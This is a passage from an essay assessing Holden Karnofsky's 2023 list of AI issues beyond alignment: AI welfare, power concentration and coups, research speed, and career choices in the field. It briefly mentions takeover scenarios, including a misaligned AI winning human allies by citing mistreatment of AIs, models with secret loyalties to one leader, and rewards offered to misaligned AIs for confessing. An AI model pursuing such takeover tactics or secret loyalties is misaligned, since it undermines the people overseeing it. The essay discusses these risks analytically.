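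Karnofsky's own concern had shifted from persuasion by strangers to relationships with AI companions. He worried that many people would become intensely attached to them, which could harm people's mental health and give misaligned AI human allies. He suggested tracking how many people say they are in love or close friends with an AI, and finding ways to discourage such attachments. He was more hopeful about forecasting. He thought AI might soon predict events far better than humans can, which would be the kind of truth-seeking use he had wanted to come first.

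### Digital minds

In 2023 Karnofsky wanted people to settle good principles for digital minds in advance. Two years later, he thought there was a very good chance that nobody would ever know more than people already did about whether AI systems are "really conscious", and he wasn't sure that it mattered. He expected people to form friendships and working relationships with AI systems and to conclude that they should at least avoid treatment the systems object to.

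This led Karnofsky to a more practical approach to AI welfare. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called it "really tractable" and said that Anthropic had one person working on it full time and was hiring another. Developers can ask a model about its preferences in several ways and check whether the answers agree. They can also let it end a conversation, or give it some computing power to use as it chooses. Karnofsky expects society to eventually decide that some AI systems deserve consideration, and thinks that having already tried these measures will be useful then.

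The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, questioned how anyone could call the problem tractable without knowing whether models experience anything. Training makes this harder to find out, because developers can train a model to report that it is happy, miserable or neither. Karnofsky said some people think that training a model to have a good time might really give it one, while others think it might only hide a problem. He wanted developers to keep at least one model to study whose reports they hadn't shaped. Even then, consistent answers would show only that the model has stable preferences in what it says, which is weaker evidence than a sign of suffering.

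He also connected the treatment of AI systems to AI takeover. He said that if he were an AI trying to seize power, he would try to win human supporters by pointing to how badly humans treated AI systems. Decent treatment would weaken that appeal. For similar reasons, he wanted rules about when researchers may deceive AI systems in experiments. Humans might someday want to offer a misaligned AI a reward for admitting its aims and helping to catch other misaligned AIs, and the offer would work only if the AI had reason to believe it.

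These proposals largely avoid the uncertainty that made Karnofsky hesitate in 2023, because letting an AI system leave a conversation does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. But they don't address votes for beings that can copy themselves. The work on coups has made his other political worry, about huge numbers of minds engineered to support one cause, more concrete. AI systems loyal to a single leader are minds of this kind, and they would be dangerous even if they had no votes and felt nothing.

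### Norms that last

Karnofsky thought some of today's norms might last because ethical attitudes change slowly. Hadshar describes a stronger mechanism in her research on power concentration. Human dictators die, but she argues that a government run by AI could preserve a ruler's values permanently. If AI did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would be ineffective, and a single global power would face no outside threat. She asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

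On this account, the norms most likely to last are the ones that developers build into AI systems. Some companies already publish a "model spec", a document that describes how their AI should behave, including whose instructions it should follow when instructions conflict. Forethought wants these documents to forbid AI systems from helping with coups. This is a more specific goal than Karnofsky had in 2023, when his main example was a universal basic income. But leaders who want to seize power may be able to rewrite the rules first.

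It doesn't follow that he was right about existing social attitudes. Stronger animal protection laws today would shape a world run by AI only if they influenced the people who controlled the systems or what developers put into them. The mechanism works just as well for a ruler whose values are far from society's.

### Speed and slowing down

How much AI will speed up research matters for almost everything on Karnofsky's list. In July 2025 he estimated that if AI can match human AI researchers mind for mind, there is about a 50% chance that AI will then advance at least as much in six to twelve months as it did in several earlier years.

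Karnofsky explained both sides by imagining an AI company that suddenly gains a million copies of its few dozen best researchers. Sceptics reply that the company would have no more chips than before, so it couldn't run many more experiments or train many more models. Karnofsky thinks computing power can't be the only limit, since companies clearly want to hire more such people and Meta was making some researchers enormous offers. He also argues that a company with many talented researchers and few chips would reorganise its work around methods that need less computation.

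Another objection is that the number of human researchers has grown enormously over the past 50 years without speeding up progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Karnofsky accepts this explanation, but expects AI to increase the supply of researchers far more, enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. He recommends watching AI's ability to do AI research as a warning sign. This ability is easier to measure than most other dangerous ones, because companies are already trying as hard as they can to automate AI research.

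Karnofsky has become more specific about whether anyone can slow AI development. He told 80,000 Hours that the common view of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer to go slower if the others did too, explains "almost nothing" about the problem, because too many of the companies and people involved don't believe in the risks or accept them for a chance at enormous success. He also argued that Anthropic's rivals would welcome its departure from the race and that it would help them recruit. He repeated the first point when he later defended Anthropic's retreat from pausing on its own.

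Karnofsky gave no direct evidence about what the rival companies want, and they may want different things. Those that would prefer to slow down still face a coordination problem with one another, even if others would race regardless.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest against voluntary restraint, since a single determined company could spoil an informal agreement. It is much weaker against rules that bind everyone, which he supports. He told Wiblin that he would like AI progress to be slower, and that on a scale of 0 to 10 humanity's handling of AI was "pretty close to a 0". He saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, because real assurance would require an end to the race and the same rules for every developer. Someone who shares his view of the rivals would therefore rely mostly on regulation rather than coordinated agreements, the other remedy he named in 2023.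 Any one country's law would still leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so governments would face a similar coordination problem.

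## Did the post change what people work on?

Karnofsky's 2023 post has had little documented influence. A few researchers with similar interests cited it in early 2024, but none of them credited it with changing their minds. The problems on his list, particularly power concentration, have since attracted much more attention. Most of that attention came two years or more after the post, and other causes are more likely.

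### Who cited it

The copy of the post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, drew few comments. The post's most prominent reader, William MacAskill, announced in early 2024 that he would focus on what he called "Grand Challenges", hard-to-reverse decisions that humanity would face during very fast technological progress even if alignment succeeded. His examples included what rights to give digital beings, who controls an automated military and how to govern a race for resources in space. He called Karnofsky's post "excellent" and recommended it alongside work by the researcher Lukas Finnveden.

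MacAskill's choice of subject had large effects because he founded Forethought, which produced much of the later research on coups and on preparing for fast progress. But he mentioned Karnofsky to show that other people were raising these issues too. He had also done some exploratory research on them over the previous year, starting at about the time the post came out. The timing is consistent with Karnofsky having prompted his interest, but also with the two having reached the subject separately.

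In January 2024, Finnveden published a series of project lists and thanked ten people, including Karnofsky, for comments and discussion. (The copy on Forethought's website leaves Karnofsky out of the thanks.) Finnveden worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had cofounded and led, so any influence may have come more through conversation than through the post. Another researcher listed things that might matter as much as keeping AI under human control, and gave Karnofsky's blog one sentence in a survey of related writing.

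Other people were thinking about similar issues independently of Karnofsky. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had worked for years on ways other than alignment to prevent AI from causing suffering. In April 2023 a speaker at a Stanford conference argued that aligned AI wouldn't by itself secure the welfare of digital minds, prevent catastrophic conflict or bring moral progress. The speaker's review of related work discussed three other writers but not Karnofsky.

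### From issues to projects

Karnofsky had mostly named issues and asked questions about them. Finnveden's lists, now collected in Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), break similar issues into tasks for one person or a small group. Finnveden had already argued in a memo that these problems shouldn't all wait for AI's help, so he spends little time on why they matter. He labels the projects by the skills they need, such as machine learning, philosophy, survey work or advocacy, and readers can search for ones that suit them.

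On governance, one of Finnveden's favourite projects is to draft norms for how states and AI companies should act if an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, might be coming. On epistemics, he suggests founding an organisation to start using AI to investigate important questions. This is close to Karnofsky's hope that early AI would serve truth-seeking, but it includes a first step someone could take. On digital minds, Finnveden proposes developing existing ideas for what AI companies could do in enough detail to make them easy to adopt.

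The last example shows how a project can get around Karnofsky's doubt about choosing goals, since a researcher can work out how a company would carry out a cheap precaution without settling which digital beings should have rights. By 2025 Anthropic was working on such precautions, though that doesn't show that Finnveden's list prompted the work.

Karnofsky warns in his post that misaligned AI could take control. Finnveden adds backup plans for that case. One is to study which of an AI system's personality traits are easy to influence, in the hope of making a misaligned system less bad. Most of the entries are informal notes, and Finnveden warns that many need more thought before anyone could start on them.

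### What changed later

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that it had added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking. It had put AI risk first since 2016, but its main article on the subject was mostly about AI systems with goals of their own. It thought that working on power grabs might be even more important than working on AI takeover, because so few people were working on them. It also acknowledged that the problem might look less pressing after more research, or might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

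The announcement doesn't mention Karnofsky's post. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups is a likelier influence, since it came out in April 2025, the same month 80,000 Hours first published its own article on power concentration. Both organisations also use the term "secret loyalties". 80,000 Hours had listed "risks of stable totalitarianism" before the revision, so the worry wasn't new to it. Any influence from Karnofsky's post may have come through MacAskill, who cofounded 80,000 Hours and established Forethought.

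By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours divided its list into core problems and emerging priorities. Most of Karnofsky's issues have a rough counterpart there and in Finnveden's series:

| Karnofsky's issue (2023) | Finnveden's project lists (2024) | 80,000 Hours' list (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Backup plans in case alignment fails | Power-seeking AI systems (core) |
| Power imbalances | Governance during explosive growth; cooperation | Extreme power concentration, great power conflict (core); catastrophic AI misuse (emerging) |
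| Early applications of AI | Epistemics | AI-enhanced decision making (emerging) |
| New life forms | Sentience and rights of digital minds | Moral status of digital minds (emerging) |
| Persistent policies and norms | No separate list | No separate entry |
| Slowing development | No separate list | No separate entry |

The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who divided up the subject might choose similar headings. 80,000 Hours also includes problems that Karnofsky didn't list, such as gradual disempowerment (people losing influence as AI takes over their roles) and "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale).

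People are still spread very unevenly across AI risks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other AI risks have only tens. If 50 people moved from alignment to a field of 50, alignment would lose 5% of its workforce and the other field would double.

A single estimate can't show how much either side has grown since Karnofsky wrote. The smaller fields have probably grown somewhat, though, because they started from so little. By 2023, at most 10 person-years of work had gone into protecting human deliberation, an amount 20 people could match in six months.

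### How many people should switch?

In October 2025 MacAskill proposed a much larger shift within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Its classic causes are global health, farm animals, AI safety and preventing pandemics. He suggested that about 15% of its members should work mainly on other problems for now, and 30% or more over time. He also suggested that at least half should consider moving into such work within a few years.

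Karnofsky argued for working on these issues largely because they are neglected. Fellowships already bring a steady supply of people into AI safety, and he wrote that some employers offer newcomers around $1 million a year, including shares. Many of the other fields have almost no route in. He thought that making a badly neglected problem, such as AI-enabled coups or AI rights, more concrete might be the most valuable work available.

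MacAskill also cautioned that these fields can't yet absorb many people because they have few organisations to join and few training programmes. He expected a period of much discussion in which some people would do early research or build the missing institutions, while most followed other careers and watched for a good time to switch. He compared these fields to work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics around 2014.

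One reader replied that even a small influx could go wrong. The reader agreed that work on digital minds and similar subjects might be as important as AI safety, but thought it was much harder to do well. Newcomers would have few mentors and little feedback, so they could easily achieve nothing or push a young field in a bad direction. The people most likely to succeed would also be valuable in AI safety. The reader also suspected that members of the movement overrate speculative, philosophical work because they enjoy it.

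This objection is a good reason to be selective about who goes first, but if everyone waits for a mentor, nobody will gain the experience to become one. The danger also depends on the kind of work. A mistaken paper about AI consciousness mostly wastes its author's time, whereas a successful campaign for a mistaken law could be hard to undo. In practice the reader advised, much as MacAskill did, that most people keep these problems in mind as something they could turn to in three or four years if better opportunities appear.

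Another critic doubted that anyone could solve the problems in time without pausing AI development for decades, since protecting AI welfare, for example, may require a good understanding of consciousness. People whose jobs and status depended on having an answer might grow overconfident in it and resist a pause. MacAskill, who also favours slowing down, replied that the aim should be to do as much good as possible, even if the problems aren't fully solved. If the value of extra time rises with the logarithm of its length, extending the period of fastest progress from six months to a year would be worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier.

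That reply is persuasive where partial answers help. Better checks for secret loyalties, for instance, are useful even if they catch only some. The reply is less persuasive for decisions that can't be revised, such as permanently settling who gets to vote, which people might need to get right the first time.

### Karnofsky's own advice

Karnofsky made little effort to move people into the neglected areas. In February 2023, a month after the overview, he published *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, which links to the overview and repeats its warning about power imbalances. But the jobs it recommends are mostly in AI safety research, information security, AI companies, government, politics and forecasting, and none is specifically about digital minds or lasting norms. He thought one more good person in security might help as much as one more in alignment, because the theft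 of a powerful AI system could make almost every other risk worse.

Anyone who wanted to work on the rest of his list had to look among the "low-guidance" options at the end. One of these is to think of further issues and what governments or companies could do about them. Karnofsky considered this valuable but hesitated to recommend it as a main career, since it suits people who need very little direction. He advised all readers not to rush into a job that fitted them poorly, and said they could build skills outside AI and stay financially and psychologically able to switch later. He also warned that somebody would almost certainly consider their work useless or harmful, whatever they chose.

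Karnofsky's own priorities stayed narrow in 2023. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he named four: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security.

He returned to the subject in January 2024 with *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*. Two years earlier he had found it hard to point to concrete openings, but now he could list jobs with clear goals at established organisations. Many of these jobs involved testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and he hoped such tests would lead to international rules. He said "safety" included more than alignment, such as power imbalances and new kinds of minds. But he mostly looked for organisations with at least ten open roles, which would rule out nearly every group in a field of a few dozen people. The list included Anthropic and OpenAI, and he disclosed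 a financial interest in both through his wife.

His next roles followed the same priorities. He was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff, which the company didn't announce but confirmed to Mathews and Goldman. According to Harvard's short profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, he works on designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and preparing for highly advanced AI.

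Karnofsky gave his reasons for working at Anthropic in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks a leading AI company can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, try out policies that governments might later require, and learn early what advanced AI can do. Critics answer that helping Anthropic stay ahead speeds up the race. Because of his wife's stake in the company, people wouldn't have seen him as independent no matter where he worked.

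His advice had broadened considerably by the time of the same interview. He recalled that around 2016, AI safety mostly meant theorising or persuading other people to care, and nobody could easily tell whether their work was succeeding. By 2025 he saw plenty of "well-scoped object-level work", meaning projects with a clear aim and a checkable result, and he listed 39 of them. Many concern alignment, but others come from the neglected part of his 2023 list, such as asking AI systems about their preferences, tracking how attached people become to AI companions and stopping anyone from building secret loyalties into a model.

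Karnofsky recommends using personal fit to choose among jobs that all look promising. He thinks estimates of impact are too uncertain to help much beyond a certain point, while people have a better idea of where they would thrive. He is wary of anyone forcing themselves into a job they hate for its high theoretical impact. He also thinks most people should join an existing organisation, since the need for founders was greater five years earlier. That advice makes sense for AI safety as a whole, but fields with only tens of people still need founders.

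### Choosing a problem

MacAskill, Karnofsky and the reader who replied to MacAskill disagree about how important these problems are compared with alignment, but none of them would advise most newcomers to start with these problems. Someone who works best with a manager and regular feedback will find more suitable jobs in alignment, security or testing AI systems. Some of those jobs also prepare people to move to these problems later. For example, an engineer who learns to protect models from theft could later work on preventing insiders from tampering with them.

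The neglected fields suit the smaller group of people who can work for months with little guidance and already have a specific project in mind. They could start with something small and checkable, such as writing out one precaution in enough detail for an AI company to adopt, and ask critical readers whether it would work. They can hold off on advocacy until they have better reason to be confident in the goal.

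Age matters too. MacAskill estimated in 2025 that a typical 20-year-old student would need about three years to begin contributing to AI safety, which means 2028 at the earliest. If AI advances quickly, that could be too late for the most important alignment work, but questions about AI rights or the division of power would still need answers. He admitted that the argument wasn't yet decisive, but it gives students more reason than experienced engineers have to learn about these questions now.
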